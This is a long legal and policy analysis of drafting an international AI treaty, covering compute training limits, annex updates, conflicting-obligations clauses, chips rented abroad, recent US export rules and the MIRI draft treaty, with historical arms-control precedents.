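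As of late 2026 the Commerce Department still controls chips by performance, and its interim rule of 16 November extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The department said it wanted to prevent anyone from circumventing existing restrictions this way, CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported. Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company based in China, or in one of about 20 other places, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must check who ultimately owns their customers, and the licence requirement exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops, as Mint's *Nvidia chip row* explains.

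Customers can stay under the new limit too. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to do 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 750 would take about sixteen days, so a Chinese company could rent just under the limit and complete a run that A and B have banned. The threshold counts linked data centres together, but a company could apparently rent from several unconnected ones without reaching it.

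According to The Vanguard USA, the same rule formally rescinded a January 2025 regulation that first put model weights on the US control list, and that the department says it never enforced. If A and B dropped an item from their treaty's list in this way, D could reasonably take the removal as permission.

### Open wording and technical annexes

Drafters who want to prevent that inference often write "including but not limited to" before the list. Scher and colleagues do this repeatedly, for instance when defining the methods that developers use to create advanced models. The phrase makes it hard for A to argue that something is allowed because it isn't on the list. However, lawyers often interpret open wording by the examples next to it. A ban on transferring chips to C, "including but not limited to sale and lease", would cover a loan, but probably not sending engineers to C to build a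 data centre. The phrase also doesn't extend a numerical limit, so adding it to the October 2022 rule would not have brought the A800 under the rule.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention improves on a list of banned chemicals by banning all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine. It uses lists mainly to decide what companies must declare and inspectors must check. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, no list included it, but the convention already banned it as a weapon.

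The MIRI draft's definitions similarly provide that anyone who develops AI above the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This makes Article I, the general ban on superintelligence, easier for B to use than its wording alone suggests, because once B has proved that A carried out a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it doesn't have to prove what A wanted the model for.

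For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft uses a whitelist instead of a list of prohibitions. Developers may use only the techniques on the whitelist, which the technical body maintains, and must ask permission to use a new method. This is a heavy burden on honest researchers, but inspectors have to approve these runs anyway. A whitelist would be much less suitable for everyday trade, where officials would have to approve every new product.

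Another way to keep a list current is to put the details in a technical annex, which the parties can change without ratifying a treaty amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation's executive council can recommend a technical change to an annex. The change takes effect if no party objects within 90 days; otherwise, all the parties decide together. The parties agreed to add the Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning.

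The Washington treaty had no such procedure. Article XXI provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after eight years a developer could match a model that once took 10^24 FLOP with about 1.5 × 10^20. (The draft bans research into more efficient training in order to slow this down.)

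A list in a treaty annex can be updated only as quickly as the procedure for changing it allows. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than 40 governments agree on lists of sensitive exports, adds items only by consensus and usually considers changes once a year. Adding an item can take three years, according to CSIS, and Russia, as a member, can block additions. The MIRI draft leaves many details to annexes, including a more precise definition of an AI chip, but those annexes are unwritten.

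### Thirty days under the MIRI draft

When even an annex would be too slow and inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can use the draft's thirty-day emergency power to change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that parties must declare or the boundaries of restricted research. After the thirty days, the United States and China can each block the change.

Such a power matters mainly for sudden jumps, since the ordinary threefold efficiency gain a year comes to less than 10 per cent in thirty days. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate in the draft. After another jump that large, a developer could match a model at the 10^24 limit with only 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would complete that run in about four hours, so a council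 that needed a week to convene would act too late.

It is unclear whether the emergency change would last thirty days. The draft says that it "remain[s] in effect" for that time, but the same article lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, and the commentary says that these decisions must survive the veto. A could therefore claim the right to cancel the change on the second day. The article also does not say whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31.

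The power also doesn't directly cover the A800 problem, because the Director-General can't change chip definitions immediately. Those changes would have to wait for the ordinary procedure. The draft has less need for quick changes to chip definitions than the American rule did, because it counts a cluster's processing power and would have treated an H800 the same as an H100.

The veto causes a worse problem. Suppose D finds a way to train a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP, and A's government welcomes this. The Director-General lowers the limit, A vetoes the change after thirty days, and the old limit returns. A can now say that the parties considered banning this run and decided not to, which is a stronger argument than it had before. The drafting history of SALT II helped the United States in the same way. Drafters could reduce the damage by adding that nobody may infer permission from a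 lapsed change. They could also let B suspend some of its own obligations, such as approving chip sales to A, while the disagreement lasts.

### Binding states to terms they never accepted

One objection to fast updates is that they can bind a state to limits its parliament never approved. A's parliament ratified a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and an official whom nobody in A elected can lower it to 10^23 overnight. The usual reply is that A consented to the procedure when it ratified the treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works this way. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote of its parties can tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party after six months, including any that voted against it. In practice, the parties have always reached consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state can refuse to ratify.

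That reply does not always satisfy national courts. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to enforce later decisions by the Montreal parties on exemptions for a pesticide. It held that the decisions were not law in the United States, partly because it doubted that Congress could have delegated such power to an international body. An emergency change to a training limit might meet the same problem unless Congress had told an agency in advance to implement such changes.

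Under the MIRI draft, the objection has little force for the two founding states, since either can end a change within thirty days. It is much stronger for other states. If C joined the treaty later, the Executive Council could invite it to take part in debates, but C would have no vote unless the founders gave it a seat. American and Chinese officials could lower C's limits without its consent, and C could only comply or leave. The drafters prefer few decision-makers because that makes changes quicker, but a state that expects to be treated this way has less reason to join, and the draft depends on nearly every state joining.

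How much consent matters also depends on what is changing. Lowering a number within a range the parties agreed on in advance is a modest use of delegated power. Redrawing the boundaries of restricted research could make a scientist's work illegal within a day, and in the United States it would raise free speech questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the closest American precedent, a rule that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, has never been fully tested in court on constitutional grounds.

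Companies lose some of the main benefit of a list if it can change overnight. D may be halfway through an approved run when the limit drops. The American rule of November 2026 gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, and a treaty could similarly let approved runs finish unless inspectors find a specific danger. For states without a vote, drafters could follow the Montreal Protocol by letting the council tighten existing limits for everyone but requiring ratification for new kinds of prohibition. C could then see, before joining, the most that others could impose on it.

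## What does a promise not to take on conflicting obligations add?

Promises that A makes to other states can also undermine its treaty with B. Suppose A signs a defence pact with C that commits A's national laboratory to training a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and sharing it with C's army. A cannot keep both promises. A no-conflicting-obligations clause forbids A to sign the pact, so A breaks its treaty with B as soon as it signs, before any training begins.

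The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, put a promise not to take on conflicting obligations into four nuclear arms treaties. In SALT II it is Article XIII, next to the catch-all, and the contents page of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) already lists it as a separate article. The three later treaties have a clause on obligations but no catch-all.

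| Treaty | What each party promises not to take on | What else the article contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979), Article XIII | International obligations that would conflict with the treaty | Nothing | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty (1987), Article XIV | International obligations or undertakings that would conflict with it | A promise to comply with the treaty | Ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew |
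| START I (1991), Article XVI | The same as the INF Treaty | A duty to consult about ambiguities, and an exception for existing cooperation | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010), Article XIII | The same as the INF Treaty | The same as START I, plus a ban on transferring the limited weapons to third parties | Expired in February 2026 |

The small change in wording after SALT II matters for AI because governments often cooperate on AI through expressly non-binding memorandums. Article XIII of SALT II mentions only "obligations", according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, added "or undertakings", and START I repeated the phrase. According to the US government's analysis of START I, hosted by the Federation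 of American Scientists, the later wording covers informal arrangements between governments as well as formal written agreements. A could plausibly argue that a non-binding memorandum creates no obligation and so falls outside the SALT II wording, but that argument is much weaker against the later wording.

The same analysis calls the first two sentences of START I's Article XVI, which contain the promise and the duty to consult, "redundant" because they restate customary law and the existing duties of the treaty's consultative commission. The United States valued the article for its last sentence, which exempted existing cooperation with allies. Calling the promise redundant slightly undervalues it, because B can complain about a conflicting pact as soon as it learns of one, without waiting for A to carry it out, and A's diplomats can refuse C's request by citing a specific article.

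### Contracts, habits and unilateral acts

The clause applies only if A's government has made a promise to another state or an international organisation. If D signs a contract with C's defence ministry to train a forbidden model, that is a commercial obligation between a company and a foreign government, not a promise by A, even if A's ministers encouraged it. But if A sends C a letter guaranteeing that D will deliver, A has made a promise and the clause applies.

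Informal practice is harder to classify. C's national data centre might reserve chips for A's army every spring without the two governments having agreed to it. B could argue that such a regular favour must reflect an understanding, but it would have to infer this from the favour itself. If C trains a model on its own initiative and publishes the weights, and A's army downloads them, the clause would not apply because there is no agreement of any kind.

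The four treaties also do not forbid a party to keep a conflicting agreement that it already has, because a state can "assume" only a new obligation. Article 8 of the 1949 treaty that founded NATO addresses this by having each member also declare that none of its existing engagements conflicts with the treaty. If A and B copied that declaration, each would have to review its agreements before signing, and a false declaration would be a breach.

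The meaning of "conflict" is also disputed. In 1953 the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks argued that two treaties conflict, strictly speaking, only when a state cannot comply with both at once. On that definition, A could lawfully promise C the chips for a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A's treaty with B bans training but not selling chips, so A can keep both promises by delivering the chips and not training. In 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission used a wider definition, under which one treaty can conflict with another by frustrating its goals. B would rely on that definition, and the two governments would again be arguing about the treaty's purpose.

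Drafters can avoid the argument by adding a rule against supplying chips for such runs. A's promise to C would then conflict with the treaty under either definition. Alternatively, they could extend the clause to any undertaking "to assist conduct that this treaty forbids to a party". Without either addition, the clause covers little more than agreements in which A promises to break the training ban itself.

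### If A signs the pact anyway

A's pact with C would normally still be valid, even if A had promised B not to make it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void for conflict with another rule only if that rule is one of the few that no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide, and a limit on computation is not one of them. A's promise to B also cannot take away C's rights under the pact, because under Article 34 a treaty between A and B does not bind C without its consent.

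Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. When the parties are not all the same, the treaty that two states share governs relations between them. A therefore owes B compliance with the training ban and owes C the model. The convention does not determine which promise A should keep. It only preserves A's responsibility for breaking the other and B's right to suspend or end the treaty if the breach is serious enough.

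Nicaragua was once in A's position. In 1858 it promised to consult Costa Rica before granting anyone the right to build a canal across Nicaragua. In 1914 it sold the United States an exclusive right to build one without consulting Costa Rica. Costa Rica sued Nicaragua in the Central American Court of Justice, which held in 1916 that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights. But the court refused to declare the American treaty void, because it had no jurisdiction over the United States. Nicaragua rejected the judgment, and the canal agreement lasted until the early 1970s. If an AI treaty relied on this clause alone, B would likewise have a good legal claim against A and none against C.

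B would be better protected if C accepted a duty of its own. Under Article 35 of the convention, a third state can take on an obligation without joining the treaty, provided that the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts in writing. A letter from C promising not to ask A for help with forbidden training would be enough, if the treaty provided for such letters. Article 36 makes it easier for a third state to acquire a right. If A and B intend to give C a right, C is presumed to agree unless there is some sign that it does not. An ally might therefore later claim an exception written for it as its own right, so drafters should state that exceptions give no rights to anyone outside the treaty.

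### The exception for Trident

START I, which limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, contains the best-known exception of this kind. Britain buys the Trident missiles on its submarines from the United States under a 1963 agreement that originally covered an earlier missile. A legally binding statement accompanying the treaty, the First Agreed Statement, banned both sides from transferring the limited weapons to third states. Without an exception, the sales to Britain would have been illegal.

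The *START Treaty*, as published by the U.S. State Department, exempts "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations" that a party had with a third state at signature. According to the US analysis, Soviet negotiators first tried to limit the phrase to the Trident II missile, and then to submarine-launched missiles generally, but the United States rejected both limits. It understood the pattern as American help in maintaining an independent British deterrent, whatever weapon that required. In the final plenary meeting, the Soviet side described the pattern as "currently" consisting of the supply of Trident II. The word "currently" left room for a successor. The Soviet Union also stated that it had no such patterns.

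The exception applied to the clause on obligations and the transfer ban, but left the numerical limits on American forces unchanged. In July 1990 the chief US negotiator confirmed that the United States would treat any missile launched from American soil as American, within the treaty's limits, whereas launches of British missiles from British submarines were solely Britain's business. The Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* also required each transfer under the exception to be reported to the other side within 48 hours, with the number and type of items, the date and the place.

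New START kept the exception and moved the transfer ban into the same article. During the 2009 talks, the Russian negotiator, Koshelev, asked the Americans to replace "third States" with "third Parties" in the ban, according to *Cable 09GENEVA991*, a leaked American report published by WikiLeaks. The signed treaty bans transfers to "third parties", which ordinarily includes companies, while the exception still protects only cooperation with a third state. An AI treaty would need the same difference in wording, because a cloud company in C is more likely to buy A's chips than C's government is.

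However, the exception would do much more damage in an AI treaty if it were copied without changes. In 1991 the United States had one relevant partner and the Soviet Union had none. A might have chip and data-centre arrangements with twenty states and could describe nearly all of them as a pattern of cooperation in AI. If C's national laboratory had been renting chips to D for years, A could say that the rental of a much larger cluster merely continued the pattern.

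A and B could limit this by exchanging lists, before signing, of the arrangements they want to keep. Each list would name the partner, the kind of chips or services and the yearly quantity, and anything not listed would have no protection. If A declared sales of 20,000 H100s a year to C and then sold 60,000, the extra 40,000 would fall under the ordinary rules. The START I reporting duty would let B compare reported deliveries with the declared figure, although B would need some way to check the reports.

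The cut-off date needs equal care. START I protected whatever existed "at the time of signature", so a party could in principle have signed a generous arrangement with an ally the week before and had it protected. A and B could instead use the day they announced the negotiations. They could also make each protected arrangement expire after, say, three years unless both agreed to renew it. The treaty should also state, as the American statement of 1990 did for missile launches, that cooperation with an ally never excuses a party from its own limit.

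C would object that it had planned its data centres around chips that A had promised, and that A and B were now cutting its supply without consulting it. This objection is fair. Protecting a declared quantity of chips until a known date answers part of it, and gives C a reason to join the treaty before the protection ends.

### Agreements on chips and AI since 2025

The United States would have to list several recent arrangements. In May 2025 it announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said that the Emirates had committed to align its national security rules with American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal would let the Emirates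 import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

Suppose the United States is A, China is B and the Emirates is C. The American commitments in the partnership are probably "undertakings" in the START I sense, but probably not "obligations" in the SALT II sense. They do not conflict with the one-sentence training ban, because the announced terms do not require the United States to train a model or to permit a run above the limit at home. But the chips could easily be used for a run above the limit. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 35,000 H100s would take about eight hours to do 10^24 FLOP, and GB300s are considerably faster.

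Under the MIRI draft, the result would differ, because sales of advanced chips need the technical body's approval. A promise to supply a fixed number every year would conflict with the treaty unless it was subject to that approval. But the partnership already exists, so the United States would not be "assuming" it, and an exception worded like START I's would protect it outright. China would presumably refuse to sign on those terms or ask for a low declared quantity.

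The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain signed in September 2025, is easier to reconcile with a ban. It is a memorandum on joint work in AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. It is not legally binding, and the United States suspended work on it in December 2025 during a trade dispute. Its plans for using AI in scientific research don't require models of any particular size. If a joint project later needed a run above the limit, the two governments could change the project, and the United States would break the treaty only if it went ahead with the run.

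The trade agreement that the United States signed with Malaysia in October 2025 is more formal, and its terms are worded as obligations. In it, Malaysia promises to align with American export controls and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them by supplying what American firms may not sell. The agreement's future has been uncertain since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it was meant to reduce. The promise on export controls would support a training ban, since restricted chips might pass through Malaysia. It would conflict with an AI treaty only if that treaty required Malaysia to permit a sale that the United States had forbidden.

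The Malaysian agreement also contains a provision similar to the no-conflicting-obligations clause. If Malaysia makes a new trade agreement with a country that jeopardises essential American interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own agreement and restore its earlier tariffs. Malaysia thus remains free to sign, but knows the possible consequences. A and B could adopt a more equal version, in which either could suspend chip sales to the other if the other signed a conflicting pact with an ally and would not withdraw from it. B could then respond to A's pact with C, even though the pact remained valid.

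## How could the text reach an ally that hosts the computing?

Company D can train abroad without any pact between governments. It opens an account with a cloud company in State C, copies its training data there and starts a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on rented chips. D's engineers can do all of this from A, and D imports no chips and owns nothing in C.

Three states could take on a duty to prevent this. A could promise to stop its companies from training above the limit anywhere, and it can fine D. The state that supplied the chips, which might be A, B or another state, could promise to sell only to data centres that refuse such work, and it can withhold the next shipment. C could promise not to host the training, and it can send its police into the data centre. A treaty between A and B can bind A, and the supplier if that is A or B, but it binds C only if C agrees.

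### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies already train models on rented chips abroad, though they do so to get around American export controls, not a treaty. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news report. The chips came in 32 server racks under a contract worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought them only after finding its Chinese customer. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those racks could finish D's run in about a week.

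Telepolis also relays reports that the Chinese internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented Southeast Asian data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the US government has made a similar allegation against a third developer, Moonshot AI.

The total amount of rented computing is uncertain. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train leading models, it puts the share at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The analysts call these numbers illustrative, and in April they had estimated the rented share of all Chinese computing at more than a third. The locations are better established. The research group Epoch tracks overseas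 sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the capacity it tracks. If other treaty partners' companies cluster in the same way, a promise from one or two hosts would cover most of the computing they rent abroad, at least until the tenants moved.

### What US law has and has not covered

For years the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), advised that renting out computing was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 it qualified that advice without withdrawing it. BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies anywhere was a "red flag" if they would train models for companies headquartered in China, because the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models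 capable of supporting such uses could be added to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes the guidance. Under it, a cloud company could still train an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese client.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the government extend export controls to cover remote access to an item when its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress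 ends in early January 2027. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's own version, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and should be widened.

BIS issued a rule on rented chips in November 2026 without waiting for the bill. The rule makes the foreign operator responsible as well as the exporter. If an operator bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. If an exporter's customer refuses to identify its own clients, BIS presumes the exporter knows that the use is forbidden. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law authorises all of this, because BIS had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers.

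BIS now also says that some renting was already illegal. A 2023 rule forbade exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS reads those words to include a data centre that gives such a company more than half of its computing. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) treats this as a retroactive ban. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (The Straits Times) also contradicts BIS's reading, reporting that data centres could lawfully serve Chinese companies until 16 November. A and B would have the same argument if their treaty banned only the "transfer" of chips to D. They could avoid it with one sentence defining transfer to include remote access.

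The American rule is also one-sided, as a national measure may be. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese developer can apparently still rent chips in Virginia. It also places no limit on what an American developer may train in Malaysia. China would hardly accept those terms in a treaty, and would want the same cap to apply to American companies abroad.

### Germany's schools in the Soviet Union

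In the 1920s Germany used foreign hosts to get around the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace treaty that forbade it an air force, tanks, submarines and poison gas. The Soviet Union, which was not a party and wanted German technology, let the German army run a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a gas testing ground near the Volga. About 120 German fighter pilots trained at Lipetsk before the two governments ended the arrangement in 1933.

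German shipyards set up a submarine design office in The Hague in 1922, with secret support from the German navy. The Netherlands had been neutral in the First World War and was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles. The office designed submarines for foreign navies, including Finland's, and one of the Finnish boats, the *Vesikko*, was the prototype for Germany's first new U-boats. The first entered service in June 1935, within two weeks of an agreement in which Britain accepted that Germany could have submarines again.

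Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from sending military missions abroad and required it to stop its nationals from leaving to train foreign forces. The army got round this by formally discharging the officers it sent. Article 191 banned Germany from building or acquiring submarines, but a German engineer designing one for Finland was arguably doing neither.

The Allies also had information about the military cooperation. The *Manchester Guardian* reported it in December 1926, and the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The German government fell, but the Allied inspectors, who had worked only inside Germany, left a few weeks later as planned, and the schools stayed open for more than six years afterwards. Germany had a duty on paper, but the Allies had no promise from the hosts, no right to inspect abroad, and probably no will to reopen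 the quarrel. A modern B could spot a large data centre by satellite more easily than the Allies could spot a flying school, but the satellite would not show whose model was training inside.

### Control and stationing

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead focuses on who has control. Article I forbids the nuclear-armed parties to transfer nuclear weapons, "or control over such weapons", to any recipient, directly or indirectly. Article II forbids the other parties to receive either.

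When the negotiations began, the United States already kept nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe, and the host countries' pilots trained to drop them. Moscow mainly wanted to prevent a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, in which West Germany would have had a share. Washington gave up the fleet but kept the bombs in Europe. It told its allies that stationing bombs abroad does not transfer the weapons or control over them as long as American soldiers hold them, and that the treaty would no longer apply if NATO decided to go to war. Soviet negotiators knew of this interpretation and did not contest it at the time. Many non-aligned states have since argued that the arrangement breaks the treaty. Russia eventually made the same criticism, but in 2023 it announced that it would station its own nuclear weapons in Belarus and defended this with the American argument.

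Control would be a useful test for AI, but with the opposite effect. Washington had to show that it kept control of its bombs, whereas A's control of a training run would make the run A's own act. If A's engineers in C decide what the chips compute, the ban on A's training therefore covers the run. But when D rents chips, control is divided. The operator in C controls the building and can cut the power, while D chooses the program and holds the passwords. The treaty would have to define control as deciding what the chips compute, or A will argue that the operator has control.

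Even with that definition, C's laboratory could decide on its own to train the model and keep it ready for A's army to take over in a crisis. This resembles the NATO arrangement, and A would defend it with the same argument. Model weights can also be transferred much faster than a bomb, so A would already have them by the time B learned that A had taken control.

Article 1 of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which more than 70 states have joined, forbids each party to allow the stationing, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons on its territory or at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The ban applies no matter who guards the bombs or holds the launch codes. A state that hosts another's weapons may join only if it has them removed promptly, and in 2022 the parties set a deadline of 90 days. An AI version would forbid the host ally to allow any run above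 the limit in its data centres, whoever ordered it.

No NATO member has joined that treaty, including the countries that host American bombs. Most of the states that promised not to host nuclear weapons had never been asked to. A hosting ban would also be harder to apply to chips than to bombs, because the same chips can forecast the weather and train a forbidden model on the same day. The host government would have to know who the large customers of its data centres are and roughly what they compute, so the ban would need to require data centres to report this.

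### Four ways to draft the duty

A and B can draw on these precedents in four ways. The table shows how each would apply to a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in C.

| Duty | D rents chips in C | D's subsidiary, registered in C, does the run | C's laboratory does the run for A's army |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each ban such runs on their own territory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A and B each ban such runs by their nationals anywhere | Covered | Covered only if the text includes companies that nationals own or control | Not covered |
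| A and B supply chips only to data centres that accept safeguards | Covered for chips supplied under the treaty | Covered for chips supplied under the treaty | Covered for chips supplied under the treaty |
| C signs a protocol banning such runs on its territory | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A territorial duty is the easiest to enforce, since every state polices the places its officers can enter. Such a duty would be enough if nearly every state with large data centres joined. A treaty between two parties leaves out the rest of the world, and if its duty covers only "territory", it also leaves out some of A's own facilities. For example, a data centre on A's military base in C would be on C's territory. The nuclear prohibition treaty's phrase "under its jurisdiction or control" would cover the base.

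The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for a duty that follows nationals. It requires each party to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts that people of its nationality commit anywhere. That duty covers only natural persons, so under the same wording A would have to prosecute D's chief engineer but not D. An AI treaty should name companies too, and it should cover their subsidiaries. The American rule of November 2026 offers a workable test for subsidiaries, based on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also extends beyond the direct customer to those who train models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The section on proxy developers covers the separate question of when D's acts count as A's own.

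C may resent A's law applying inside its borders. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, a Dutch court ordered one American-owned subsidiary to deliver, and the administration lifted the ban that November. A ban required by a treaty is easier to defend than a unilateral one, because A can tell C that it is keeping a promise and restricting only its own companies. But if a court in C orders D's subsidiary to finish a contracted run, A must either break its promise to B or quarrel with C.

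Conditions on supply can reach C before C has promised anything to B. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires parties to attach safeguards (inspections and material accounting) when they supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test shows why a promise of peaceful use is not enough. India made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States, and described the explosion as peaceful. Neither supplier had secured inspections.

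The equivalent for chips would be to refuse a sale unless the data centre identifies its large customers, keeps records of long runs and admits inspectors. The duty should continue after delivery, as it does under the American rule, since the operator might take on a forbidden customer a year later. Some of this would need C's cooperation, because C can refuse inspectors entry to the country.

Conditions on supply work only if the suppliers have something C still needs. They do nothing about chips C already owns, and C could turn to a supplier outside the treaty. If A makes nearly all the advanced chips, A has to do all the checking of customers, and B has to trust A to refuse sales to A's own ally. If both make chips, each has a reason to hope the other will be stricter. B should therefore ask for notice of every large sale to C, as the START I parties gave each other for the missiles that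 went to Britain.

Voluntary versions of the duty are weaker still. ABP Live reported that Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Under such a rule, a buyer with 20,000 chips could rent 9,900 of them to D.

The most complete solution is a protocol, a short agreement attached to the treaty for hosts to sign. The 1987 INF Treaty relied on a similar arrangement because American missiles were based in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, none of which was a party. The five governments signed a separate agreement with the United States that let Soviet inspectors into the bases. West Germany also had 72 shorter-range missiles of its own that the treaty did not cover, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them. The hosts cooperated because they wanted the treaty, and they did not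 have to accept the rest of its obligations.

C could likewise agree in writing to host no run above the limit for anyone, to register large data centres and to admit inspectors. Singapore's reaction to the American rule suggests that a state may accept obligations of its own even if it refuses to enforce another country's law. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would help US officials carry out checks and would act against businesses that use the country to evade those controls, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics.

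Singapore's experience also shows that checks need to establish who uses the chips. In June 2025 US officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, to verify a shipment. Megaspeed is now under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected diversion of chips to China. Officials can confirm that chips arrived by counting them in a hall, but to learn who uses them, they also need the operator's customer records and some evidence of what the chips are computing.

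C will want something in return for signing. The obvious approach is to offer it a steady supply of chips and threaten to cut that supply off if it doesn't cooperate. The United States already makes such threats unilaterally. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS has announced that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter export rules. If A is the supplier, however, the threat has little force unless A is willing to carry it out against its ally. B could make the bargain more credible by offering C something too, such as access to its market or technology.

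A and B can write the duty on nationals and the conditions on supply into their treaty without waiting for anyone else. Together, these cover D's rentals and most runs on newly supplied chips. The main case that still needs C's signature is a run by C's own laboratory on chips it already has. Only the catch-all could cover A's secret encouragement of such a run.

### Outsiders under the MIRI draft

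The MIRI draft relies mostly on restricting the supply of AI chips, with a presumption of denial for requests to transfer them to a state outside the agreement. Outsiders may still use chips remotely in monitored facilities, so a university in C could keep working on a cloud service in A or B, where inspectors would see any large run. This is better for C than a plain embargo. It also reverses the pattern in Johor, because the computing stays with the parties and the foreign customers log in from outside.

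Article I of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a second version of MIRI's text on the If Anyone Builds It website, lets only treaty parties carry out AI activities that are acceptable only under international supervision, or "own or operate" chips that could otherwise lead to superintelligence. C has not agreed to this, so legally it is a promise by A and B about whom they will supply. It cannot make C's existing data centres unlawful, and those may hold a great many chips. ChinaTalk's analysts count about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants. To deal with existing stocks, MIRI proposes bringing the host countries into the treaty through benefits, with sanctions if necessary.

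The commentary on the website compares Article I with its counterpart in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to build the weapons. MIRI's drafters consider that promise too weak, because a single superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster, and they replace it with a duty to assist, or not impede, measures against outsiders. But the new duty omits the ban on assisting others, which would have barred A from secretly paying for C's run. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, but A could deny that its payment was such an activity. The drafters could have kept the nuclear wording and added their own duty to it.

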